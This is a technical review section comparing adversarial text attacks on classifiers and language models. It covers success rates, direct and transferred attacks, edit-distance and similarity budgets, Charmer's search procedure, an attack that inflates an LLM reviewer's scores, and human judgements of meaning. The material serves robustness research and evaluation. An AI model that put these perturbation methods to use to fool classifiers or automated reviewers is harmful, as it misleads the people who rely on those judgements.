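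Success rates can differ much more between papers than between models. Guo and colleagues found that TextHoaxer succeeded on 89.6% of short film reviews against Llama 2, while Formento and colleagues found that it succeeded on 8.4% against Llama 3. Llama 3 may be more robust, but the rules also differed. Formento and colleagues required an angular similarity of at least 0.84, equivalent to a cosine similarity of about 0.88. TextHoaxer's successful examples against Llama 2 averaged a cosine similarity of 0.79, so many would have fallen below that threshold.

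### Direct and transferred attacks on language models

A direct attack uses the victim's answers to choose its edits. A transferred attack creates adversarial examples against one model and submits them unchanged to another. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) measured direct and transferred versions of a word-level and a character-level attack.

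They used 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They attacked each of three open models with TextAttack's BAE and DeepWordBug recipes, changing the questions and instructions but not the answer options. They then gave the altered questions to the other two models. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model under direct attack | BAE, direct | DeepWordBug, direct | BAE, transferred to the other two | DeepWordBug, transferred to the other two |
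|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 12 | 6 and 5 | 2 and 4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22 | 15 | 8 and 9 | 4 and 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 8 | 6 and 5 | 1 and 0 |

Dubrovsky and colleagues conclude that character-level noise has little effect on current models. This conclusion fits the transferred results better than the direct ones, where DeepWordBug matched BAE on Mistral and lowered Qwen2's score by 15 points. The tested models have at most eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

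How vulnerable a model appears also depends on the measure. DeepWordBug's direct attack lowered Qwen2's accuracy by more points than Mistral's, but Qwen2 started at 74% and Mistral at 59%. As a share of the questions each model originally answered correctly, the loss was about 20% for both.

On average across the three models, BAE lowered accuracy 1.4 times as much as DeepWordBug in direct attacks and 2.4 times as much in transferred attacks. The gap may be wider for transferred attacks because a typo's effect depends on how a particular model splits the misspelled word. BAE may also have changed what some questions asked, which would lower every model's score. A high transfer rate can therefore result from altered questions rather than a strong attack.

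Transfer also depends on the search objective. In another test, Dubrovsky and colleagues accepted an edit only if the target model answered wrongly and the other two answered correctly. With BAE, Mistral's accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2 stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%. A benchmark with questions edited against one model would put that model at a disadvantage.

Larger models were not clearly more resistant to attack. Direct BAE attacks lowered the scores of both the 3-billion- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 by 17 points, and DeepWordBug lowered both by eight. The study's results for Qwen2-7B are less reliable, because its comparison of model sizes lists losses of five and zero points where the main results list 22 and 15.

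Zhu and colleagues also found weak transfer. TextFooler lowered ChatGPT's performance by 32% when it attacked ChatGPT directly, but by 11% when it used instructions altered to fool Flan-T5-large. For DeepWordBug, the figures were 8% and 0%. The study's GPT-4 results all come from transferred attacks, because a direct attack would have cost too much. Instructions that DeepWordBug altered to fool ChatGPT lowered GPT-4's performance by 2%. Zhu and colleagues point out that this does not show that GPT-4 is more robust than ChatGPT.

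Direct and transferred success rates are not comparable. A direct attack may try hundreds of versions of a text on the victim and succeeds if any one of them fools it. A transferred attack usually tries only one version, chosen for its effect on another model. Many attacks also stop as soon as that first model's predicted label changes, so the text may only just fool the first model and have no effect on the victim.

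The denominators often differ as well. Suppose an attack on a small classifier succeeds on 720 of 900 texts, or 80%, and a large language model then misclassifies 180 of those 720 adversarial examples. The transfer rate is 25% of the 720 adversarial examples or 20% of the 900 attacked texts. If the large model had already misclassified the original versions of 40 of those 180, the attack caused 140 new errors among the 680 texts it originally got right, or 20.6%. A report should give the direct and transferred results separately and state the denominator for each.

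Some studies use an attack's name for edits that involve no search. *FLEX* (2025), a benchmark for fairness in language models, bases its character edits on TextBugger, but it uses GPT-3.5 to insert, delete or change one random character in each question. The results show how models handle occasional typos, but not how well they would withstand TextBugger.

### Prompt wording, unstable answers and missing scores

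A fine-tuned classifier always returns one of its labels, whereas a general language model writes an answer that the experimenter has to interpret. With unaltered instructions, Vicuna averaged 21% accuracy on SST-2, where random guessing would score about 50%, so many of its answers were probably not usable labels. The standard deviation between instructions was 15 points, so a harmless change of wording could shift accuracy as much as an attack.

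An unreliable baseline can make an attack appear to improve performance. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna the instructions that BERT-Attack had altered to fool Flan-T5-large, the average performance drop rate was −139%, meaning that performance after the attack averaged 2.4 times its original level. Including three worked examples in the prompt reduced models' average drop across all attacks from 33–34% to 21%.

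Attacks can also disrupt the format of the answer. Dubrovsky and colleagues limited each answer to one token and counted a response without a valid letter as wrong. Some of their edits changed the cue "Answer:" to "note", so a model that could still identify the right option might begin its reply with another word. Counting invalid answers separately would show how often this happened.

Random variation in a model's answers favours attacks that make more queries. Language models often choose among likely next words at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If a model gives a wrong label to an unchanged text with probability p each time, the chance of at least one wrong label in q independent queries is

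1 − (1 − p)^q

If a victim model has a 0.01 probability of answering wrongly at random on each independent query, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 39% over 50 queries and 63% over 100, even if the edits have no effect. Dubrovsky and colleagues set the temperature to 0, Formento and colleagues set it close to 0, and Guo and colleagues used 0.1 for Llama 2 and Vicuna. Submitting each successful text several more times would show whether the model still gets it wrong.

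Researchers also handle missing confidence scores in different ways. Dubrovsky and colleagues avoided the problem by running open models on their own computers and reading the probabilities of the four answer letters.

Formento and colleagues used the model's stated confidence to guide their attack. On SST-2 and AG's News, they prompted the model for 20 guesses at the label, then prompted it again to rate its confidence in each guess from "Lowest" to "Highest". They converted the ratings into points from 1 to 5 and used each label's share of the points in place of its probability. The attack kept synonyms that lowered the original label's share. Against Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 19.7% of SST-2 reviews, compared with 9.7% for SSPAttack, which used only labels.

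This substitute score could also guide DeepWordBug or PWWS, but the results would not be comparable with those obtained using real probabilities. The self-reported ratings are coarser, so small effects of single edits may not show up in the word ranking. Each score also takes two prompts, so researchers have to specify whether the query budget counts both.

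## Measuring and matching the size of a perturbation

Attacks with the same victim model and query budget can still differ in how much they change the text. Most studies measure this with the modification rate, edit distance or sentence-encoder similarity. A limit on any one of these is strict for some attacks and loose for others, so the choice of measure can determine how the attacks rank.

### What the three measures count

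The modification rate is the share of words that an attack changed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, define it for a text of L words as

modification rate = (number of positions i where wᵢ ≠ w′ᵢ) / L

Here wᵢ is the original word in position i and w′ᵢ is the word there after the attack. Changing one letter of a word counts the same as replacing it with an unrelated word. The formula also requires both texts to have the same number of words. If TextBugger splits "perfect" into "per fect", the five-word sentence about the actor gains a sixth word and every later word shifts by one position. A program that compares the texts position by position would count all five original words as changed, so it has to align the texts first.

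Edit distance counts characters instead of words. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it with a recurrence, which reduces a long comparison to shorter ones. Let tail(a) be the text a without its first character.

- If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other.
- If a and b start with the same character, lev(a, b) = lev(tail(a), tail(b)).
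- Otherwise, lev(a, b) = 1 + the smallest of lev(tail(a), b), lev(a, tail(b)) and lev(tail(a), tail(b)).

The three options in the last rule are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. For "perfect" and "perfcet", removing the four matching letters at the start leaves "ect" and "cet". Deleting the "e" and inserting it again after the "c" takes two edits, and no single edit is enough.

Some programs count a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit. Apache OpenNLP's documentation page *Class LevenshteinDistance* describes a measure that counts a swap as two edits and notes that the software's default measure counts it as one. This choice can affect results. Gao and colleagues found that swaps did less damage than DeepWordBug's other misspellings under the same limit of 30 edits, because each swap counted as two. If a swap counted as one, the limit would allow 30 swaps instead of 15, and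 the gap would probably close.

Edit distance ignores meaning. Turning "perfect" into "imperfect" takes two insertions, the same distance as the harmless typo "perfcet".

Sentence-encoder similarity is meant to capture meaning. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the encoder's vectors for the two texts, u and v:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The encoder is a trained model and makes mistakes. It may give a high score to a sentence in which an attack has replaced a word with its opposite, partly because opposites tend to appear in similar contexts. It may also give a low score to a misspelling that any reader would understand.

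A similarity threshold is also ambiguous without its scale. In TextAttack, the general sentence-encoder test uses cosine similarity by default, while the version for Google's Universal Sentence Encoder uses angular similarity. A threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of up to about 26° with cosine similarity but only 18° with angular similarity.

### Why one limit cannot treat typos and synonyms alike

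The table applies two possible rules to the lower-case sentence "perfect performance by the actor". The first allows at most three edits, and the second requires every word to be in the dictionary.

| Replacement for "perfect" | Words changed | Edits | At most three edits | In the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perfcet | 1 of 5 | 2 | Passes | Fails |
| spotless | 1 of 5 | 6 | Fails | Passes |
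| imperfect | 1 of 5 | 2 | Passes | Passes |
| dreadful | 1 of 5 | 7 | Fails | Passes |

The typo passes only the edit limit, and the synonym passes only the dictionary test. Using either rule alone would therefore determine whether DeepWordBug or PWWS wins on this word before either attack had queried the victim model. Using both rules is worse, because the only replacement that passes both is "imperfect", which reverses the meaning.

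Raising the limit to six edits allows "spotless", but it also lets a misspelling attack swap letters in three words, as in "perfcet performacne by the acotr". The synonym attack can then change 20% of the words and the misspelling attack 60%. Limiting both attacks to one changed word gives them the same modification rate, but it allows all four replacements in the table, including the two that reverse the meaning.

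Capitalization also affects the count. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" takes seven edits if the capitals are kept, because "P" and "p" are different characters. Researchers comparing attacks should state whether they convert the texts to lower case before measuring them.

### Absolute and length-scaled limits

DeepWordBug's limit of 30 edits is looser for short texts than for long ones. Each swap counts as two edits, so the limit allows 15 swaps in a 20-word sentence, enough to misspell three quarters of the words.

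TextAttack's recipe leaves stopwords alone and changes no word twice, so the limit of 30 edits may have no effect on a 20-word sentence. If eight of the words are stopwords, the attack can misspell only the other 12, with at most two edits each, for a maximum of 24. On a 208-word film review, the average length that Li, Xu and colleagues give for IMDB, 30 edits allow 15 two-edit swaps, enough to change 7% of the words. The limit can therefore stop the attack on a long review that needs many changes.

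Actual attacks on short texts often use far fewer edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran DeepWordBug against BERT at its default settings. It needed an average of 1.64 edits on RTE (a small set of sentence pairs), 3.74 on SST-2 (short film reviews) and 11.75 on AG's News.

A length-scaled limit divides the change by the length of the text, but researchers use different lengths. Przybyła and colleagues divide edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1 to get one part of their combined score. The toolkit TextFlint divides by the length of the sentence. The peer-review study described below divides by the average length of the two versions. These choices give nearly the same result for a typo but not for a rewrite. If an attack expands a 40-character sentence to 80 characters with 60 edits, the change is 75% of the longer version, 100% of the average or 150%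 of the original.

Scaling can also allow too many edits in long texts. A limit of 10% of characters allows three edits in the 32-character sentence about the actor and 120 in a 1,200-character review. Those 120 edits could rewrite one whole sentence, which a reader would judge by itself. Rounding matters for very short texts. Ten per cent of five words is half a word, so the rule allows either no change or a 20% change.

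According to TextAttack's documentation, its word limit can be an absolute number or a percentage, but its edit limit can only be an absolute number. To scale the edit limit with text length, users have to write a new constraint or group the texts by length and run each group with its own limit.

The same attack also changes a different share of the words in texts of different lengths. When Morris and colleagues ran DeepWordBug against BERT, its successful attacks changed 25.1% of the words in AG's News items but only 5.3% in IMDB reviews. A single percentage limit for both datasets would be much stricter on the news items.

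### A benchmark with four common limits

Li, Xu and colleagues wanted to compare ways of defending a model, so they first had to give the attacks common rules. They set four limits:

| What they limited | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 30% | 10% |
| Candidates per word | 50 | 50 |
| Sentence-encoder similarity | At least 0.84 | At least 0.84 |
| Queries per text | 50 × number of words | 50 × number of words |

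The two percentages are a compromise between a fixed and a scaled limit. AG's News items averaged 44 words in this study, so the limits allow about 13 changed words in an average news item and 21 in an average review. A single 30% limit would have allowed 62 changed words in the average review.

To choose the number of candidates, the researchers ran five attacks with 10 to 70 candidates per word. BERT's accuracy kept falling as the number grew, but only slightly beyond 50. The researchers chose the word limits in a similar way. The limits are therefore based on what the attacks needed to work well, whereas other researchers have set similarity thresholds by asking readers.

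The query limit hardly affected the three attacks in the main tests. It allowed about 2,200 queries for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review, but the attacks averaged fewer than 500 on both datasets against an undefended BERT. The limit mattered more for genetic search and PSO. Both were slow and performed poorly under it in preliminary tests, so the researchers left them out of the main tests.

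The table gives success rates against the undefended BERT on 1,000 random texts from each dataset, with average queries in brackets.

| Attack | AG's News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 79.6% (317) | 88.8% (488) |
| TextBugger | 75.0% (321) | 94.3% (439) |
| BERT-Attack | 71.0% (339) | 93.7% (412) |

Under matched limits, the attacks ranked differently on the two datasets, with TextFooler first on AG's News and last on IMDB. TextBugger and BERT-Attack were too close on IMDB to rank one above the other.

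The ranking also changed when the researchers defended BERT by training it with FreeLB++, a method that perturbs the word vectors during training. BERT-Attack, the weakest of the three attacks against the ordinary model on AG's News, was the strongest against the defended one, with a success rate of 56.2%, compared with 46.0% for TextFooler and 41.4% for TextBugger.

Holding attacks to the same rules can also remove what makes an attack distinctive. In the preliminary tests, PWWS took its synonyms from a table of word vectors instead of WordNet. By the paper's description, TextBugger did the same, so it would no longer have misspelled words. DeepWordBug still used typos, up to 50 per word. The results are better evidence of how the attacks rank and choose words than of how the complete published attacks perform.

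The similarity limit probably hurt DeepWordBug's performance. In the tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, its successful examples on AG's News had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, so many would fail a threshold of 0.84. Li, Xu and colleagues chose the three best-performing of the five attacks for the main tests, which excluded DeepWordBug. They might have chosen differently if they had limited edits instead of similarity.

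### Edit distance as the budget

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use edit distance in the way that image researchers use ε. For an original text S and a budget k, the attack may return any text in the set

Sₖ = {S′ : lev(S, S′) ≤ k}

They call a model k-robust at S if it gives every text in this set the same label as S. The definition covers inserted spaces without aligning words. But the set grows exponentially with k, so testing every text in it soon becomes impossible.

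Their attack, Charmer, searches the set one edit at a time:

1. It treats every character, every gap between characters and both ends of the text as possible places for an edit. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 such places.
2. It puts a space in each place in turn, or deletes the space if there is one already, and measures how much this weakens the victim's prediction. It keeps the 20 places with the largest effect.
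3. At each of these places it tries a deletion and every character in the dataset's alphabet. It keeps the most damaging result.
4. It stops if the label has flipped. Otherwise it starts the next round from the changed text, up to a maximum of k rounds.

Each round adds at most one edit, so the result cannot exceed the budget. Abad Rocamora and colleagues set k to 20 for AG's News and to 10 for the four datasets with shorter texts.

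With a limit of one edit (k = 1), Charmer succeeded on 64.02% of the SST-2 reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and with k = 10 it succeeded on all of them. DeepWordBug succeeded on 81.39% with a much looser limit of 30. For short reviews, using a few edits well evidently mattered more than being allowed to make many.

The table gives some of the results against BERT on AG's News.

| Attack | Success rate | Average edit distance | Average cosine similarity |
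|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 | 0.95 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.78 |
| BAE | 17.09% | 15.07 | 0.97 |
| TextBugger | 50.85% | 19.79 | 0.90 |
| BERT-Attack | 29.90% | 20.66 | 0.93 |
| TextFooler | 78.98% | 53.18 | 0.84 |

Whether DeepWordBug or TextFooler changes a text less depends on the measure. TextFooler made more than four times as many edits, but its texts were closer to the originals by the encoder's similarity score. DeepWordBug made the second-smallest changes by edit distance and the largest by similarity.

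The budgets in this experiment were unequal because the other attacks ran at their default settings. TextFooler, for example, had no limit on edits. Its average distance of 53 suggests that most of its examples would exceed Charmer's limit of 20, so an equal limit might well rank it below DeepWordBug.

Charmer's lead is more secure, because it had a higher success rate than every other attack while making fewer edits. But it probably used many more queries. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, one round on the 32-character sentence about the actor would take 65 queries to test the positions and up to 560 to test the edits. The paper reports time instead of queries, and on AG's News Charmer took 8.74 seconds per text, compared with 0.81 for DeepWordBug.

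Like average query counts, these averages leave out the texts on which an attack failed. Charmer has a faster version that tries only one place per round. On RTE, this version averaged 1.36 edits and succeeded on 89.55% of texts, while the full version averaged 1.55 edits and succeeded on 97.01%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that the fast version failed on harder texts that needed more edits. BAE succeeded on only about one text in six on AG's News, which may similarly explain its high similarity scores there.

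Two attacks limited to the same number of edits do not have equal budgets if they may make different kinds of edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer against a defence that groups similar spellings together before the model reads them. They first applied the restrictions that earlier researchers had used to test such defences. Charmer could not change a word twice, alter its first or last letter, edit words shorter than four letters, or use anything except lower-case English letters. Its success rate was 0.96%. When they removed only the restriction to lower-case English letters, the rate rose to 98.09%. A report therefore has to list the permitted characters as well as the number of edits, especially since an invisible character counts as one edit, the same as an obvious typo.

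### What a modification rate of 1% can mean

*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small edits to a scientific paper could raise its scores from a language model acting as a reviewer. It counted an attack as successful if the sum of eight scores, for qualities such as clarity and originality, rose by at least one point. The table shows how much each attack changed the text and how often it succeeded against GPT-4o-mini on one of the study's two sets of papers.

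| Attack | Modification rate | BERTScore | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | 0.73% | 0.975 | 85% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.90% | 0.982 | 87% |
| TextFooler | 7.61% | 0.989 | 89% |
| BERT-Attack | 13.62% | 0.983 | 87% |
| StyleAdv | 131.17% | 0.856 | 89% |

PuncAttack inserts punctuation marks into words, and StyleAdv rewrites whole sentences in the style of the Bible. In these figures, DeepWordBug succeeded as often as BERT-Attack with about one fifteenth of the modification rate. But this rate is the number of changed characters, not words, divided by the average length of the two versions of the sentence, and it covers only the sentences that the attack altered.

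One of the study's examples shows how much this matters. The original sentence has 20 words and 139 characters, and each attack changed one word (5%). The edit counts and character rates below are calculated from the definition.

| Attack | Change | Edits | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | "conjunction" to "c&onjunction" | 1 | 0.7% |
| BERT-Attack | "implicit" to "explicit" | 2 | 1.4% |
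| TextFooler | "model" to "paragon" | 7 | 5.0% |

The three attacks made equal changes by the usual measure, changed words, but TextFooler changed seven times as much as PuncAttack by the study's measure. BERT-Attack changed only two letters, but its change is arguably the worst of the three because it reverses the meaning of the phrase "implicit relation discovery".

The rates also measure change only within the altered sentences, not across the whole paper. If an attack alters ten of a paper's 200 sentences and all the sentences are equally long, TextFooler's rate of 7.61% within those ten amounts to 0.38% of the paper. An attack could lower its average rate by making tiny edits to many more sentences, although this would change more of the paper overall.

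Edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, so StyleAdv's average rate of 131% would require one version of a typical sentence to be nearly twice as long as the other. The software may instead have counted each substitution as both a deletion and an insertion.

An attack can have a low modification rate and still make edits that are easy to see. Lin and colleagues recruited 31 master's and PhD students and told them that a paper contained edits from a particular attack. Among those who answered, 96% found the right paragraph for DeepWordBug, 26% for TextFooler and 8% for BERT-Attack. DeepWordBug had the lowest modification rate of these three.

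The nearly equal success rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because random variation may explain some of the one-point rises. The reviewing model ran at a temperature of 0.3, and the attacks made between 25 and 54 queries per paper on average.

### Limits during the search and filters afterwards

An experimenter can apply a limit while the attack is searching or use it afterwards to filter the finished examples. The two methods can give different success rates for the same attack and limit.

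Suppose the limit is three character edits, and replacing "perfect" with either "spotless" or "perfcet" would flip the label. TextBugger keeps the most damaging replacement, so it might select "spotless", which a filter applied after the search would reject. If the limit applied during the search, TextBugger would select "perfcet" and succeed.

The difference between the two methods depends on the measure. If the limit applies only to the number of changed words, a ranked greedy search that stops at the first success has the same success rate under both methods. Every replacement for a word counts as one change, so the limit doesn't affect which replacement the search chooses. It only stops the search earlier, which saves queries. Limits on edits or similarity do affect the choice, because some replacements use more of the budget than others.

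Applying a limit during the search tends to favour attacks with many varied candidates. If TextFooler's best synonym breaks the limit, TextFooler may have dozens of others to try, whereas an attack that generates one random typo per word has no alternative for that word. Filtering after the search favours attacks whose own rules already keep the measured change small, such as DeepWordBug when the filter is on edit distance and BAE when it is on similarity.

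Filtering is especially unfair to the published version of DeepWordBug, which keeps editing until it has used its whole budget. If a researcher ran it with a limit of 30 edits and then discarded every text with more than ten, almost nothing would remain. Yet Gao and colleagues found that a limit of five was enough to make the model misclassify many texts. The published algorithm can also slightly exceed its limit, because it checks the total only before each edit. With a limit of three and swaps that count as two edits each, it would make two swaps and finish with four edits.

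In the original TextBugger paper, Li, Ji and colleagues reported that almost 80% of the adversarial texts from one set of white-box tests were within 20 edits of the original. Filtering out the rest would reduce a 90% success rate to about 72%. Rerunning the attack with a 20-edit limit might recover some of the lost successes by finding versions that need fewer edits.

Filtering only the final text is occasionally more lenient than enforcing the similarity threshold at every step of the search. Similarity can fall below the threshold after one change and rise above it after the next. A search that enforces the threshold at every step would abandon that sequence of changes, while a filter would accept the final text.

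By default, TextAttack's edit limit compares each new text with the original, but a user can have it compare with the previous version instead, as TextFooler's recipe does for similarity. A limit of three edits then applies only to each step, so an attack could swap two letters in each of five words, one word at a time, and finish ten edits away from the original.

As with queries, an experimenter can plot success against the size of the change instead of relying on a single limit. If all the points come from one unrestricted run, each point counts only the successes that happened to fall within its limit, and may understate what the attack could do under that limit. To measure the attack's strength at each limit, the experimenter has to run it separately with that limit enforced during the search.

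## Whether readers think the meaning has survived

Researchers can use edit counts and encoder scores to hold two attacks to the same limit, but these measures cannot show whether an altered text still has the same correct answer, which usually takes a human reader to judge. Published estimates of how many altered texts pass this check range from about 1% to 95%, largely because researchers asked readers different questions about different texts.

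### Four questions for readers

Researchers ask whether the correct label is unchanged, whether the meaning is unchanged, whether the text is grammatical and whether it looks altered. The table shows how a careful reader might answer these questions for four invented changes to "Perfect performance by the actor".

| Changed text | Still positive? | Same meaning? | Grammatical? | Looks altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
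| "Good performance by the actor" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Perfects performance by the actor" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Perfcet performance by the actor" | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from the spelling | Perhaps, though people make such typos |
| "Dreadful performance by the actor" | No | No | Yes | No |

Only the question about the label comes directly from the definition of an adversarial example. The question about meaning is usually stricter, since changing "perfect" to "good" weakens the praise but leaves the label positive. Occasionally it is too lenient. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

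Readers can still give a long text its original label after an attack reverses the meaning of a phrase in it. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies". Readers still gave the review the lowest possible sentiment score, presumably because the rest of it was negative.

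### How the wording changes the answers

Many early studies asked people how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this favours attacks that swap words, because two texts that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things. The "perfect" and "dreadful" sentences, for example, share four of their five words. Morris and colleagues instead highlighted the differences and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". They did not report a direct comparison of the two wordings, so it is unknown how much the wording affects people's answers.

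Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, add that people comparing two long documents may not bother to look for the few changed words. They also found that even a precise question does not always get reliable answers. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning of a sentence. The researchers then added a note that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fitted the context. They also rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch".

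### A stricter version of TextFooler

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset and had ten judges rate whether each example preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the minimum for preserving meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Judgements varied widely, and on average only about five of the ten judges chose the most common answer.

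In a separate test, judges saw a mix of original and TextFooler-altered film-review sentences and guessed which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to tighten TextFooler's rules. After people rated pairs of words with different similarity scores, they raised the minimum similarity between the old and new word from 0.5 to 0.9. With that fixed, they generated texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate those. The average rating reached "agree" at 0.98. This threshold is a cosine similarity from a BERT-based encoder, so it is not on the same scale as TextFooler's original 0.84. They also added LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, and called the result TFAdjusted.

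The table shows its effect on attacks against BERT. The last three columns give TFAdjusted's success rate with one rule removed. MNLI, like SNLI, is a set of sentence pairs.

| Data | Meaning score, TextFooler and TFAdjusted | TextFooler success | TFAdjusted success | Without word threshold | Without sentence threshold | Without grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
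| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word threshold mattered most on every dataset. Without it, the success rate on IMDB was slightly higher than that of the ordinary TextFooler, probably because the latter still requires a word similarity of 0.5. Judges' accuracy at spotting changes also fell from 69.2% to 58.8% with TFAdjusted.

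The grammar check made little difference, partly because LanguageTool misses many errors. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and, by design, for none of TFAdjusted's. But in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item.

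TFAdjusted tends to exploit this weakness. Two forms of the same word, such as "recommend" and "recommends", often have more similar vectors than synonyms do. A high similarity threshold therefore favours changes of word form, which are often ungrammatical. Morris and colleagues illustrate TFAdjusted with an example that changes "film" to "films".

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

The largest study of this kind covers more attacks but only one task. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran nine word-level attacks from TextAttack on models trained to classify film and service reviews. They showed the successful examples, mixed with unaltered texts, to 378 adults. No text was longer than 50 words.

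Readers gave the correct label to 71.86% of the adversarial texts and 88.78% of the originals. Since they also mislabeled about 11% of the unaltered reviews, the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error on the adversarial texts. The table gives the results for each attack. FGA and IGA are later versions of the genetic attack, and Kuleshov is a greedy attack named after its first author. The meaning score runs from 1 (not preserved) to 4 (preserved).

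| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
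| Original texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | Not applicable |

For the first four attacks, the share of correct labels did not differ significantly from the share for the originals. For BAE and CLARE, it was close to the 50% that guessing would give.

BAE's results show why the questions need separate answers. Readers suspected fewer of BAE's texts than of any other attack's except FGA's, but BAE tied for the worst result on both label and meaning. The words it takes from BERT can fit the context perfectly and still change what the sentence says, and its high similarity threshold evidently did not prevent this.

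The suspicion results of Dyrmishi and colleagues agree closely with those of Morris and colleagues, although their headline figures measure different things. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers flagged 60.33% of altered texts, while Morris and colleagues report that judges correctly classified 69.2% of all texts, altered or not. For TextFooler, readers in the Dyrmishi study flagged 61.5% of altered texts and accepted 78.57% of originals, which gives an accuracy of about 70% if there are equal numbers of each.

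Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly across sizes of change, so texts with almost 40% of their words altered counted as much as texts with 5% altered. These figures therefore don't describe each attack's typical output. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, which may partly explain their good scores for meaning. Larger changes made texts less clear and more suspicious, but the researchers found no effect on whether readers gave the correct label.

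Grammar errors may have made readers more suspicious, although Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that they did not. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean that the reader saw no errors. Readers suspected 44.6% of the texts in the "yes" group and 73.0% of those in the "no" group. The researchers seem to have read "yes" as meaning that errors were present. The same mistake would explain an inconsistency in the results for BERT-Attack. It appears to have the fewest texts with errors, at 23.7%, but readers who also saw the originals said it introduced errors into 55.4% of texts, more than any other attack.

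### Why many word swaps fail

A plausible cause of PWWS's low scores is that WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word. Chiang and Lee give the example "I highly recommend it". "Commend" would fit here, but WordNet also offers "urge" and "advocate", which belong to another sense of "recommend".

Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news items to fool BERT, only about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the original word. Software, not people, identified the intended sense of each word. WordNet also draws fine distinctions between senses that readers may not notice, so some of the 75.4% may be harmless.

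Other sources of replacements contained even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had changed in the same news dataset. The table of word vectors that TextFooler uses supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms per word in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. When BERT filled in the missing word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36. Most of the remaining candidates were not synonyms, opposites or other forms of the original word.

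An attack could still produce good texts if its constraints removed the bad candidates. Chiang and Lee found that similarity between word vectors separates synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, but is poor at separating synonyms that match the word's sense in the sentence from those that match another of its senses. Sentence encoders did worse. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the sentence similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when the researchers replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the cosine similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher.

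Hauser and colleagues asked people whether individual word swaps from attacks on news items and Yelp reviews preserved the meaning. Ten workers rated each swap from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 5 means "somewhat agree". Some workers saw only the two words, and others saw them in an 11-word passage.

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
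| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

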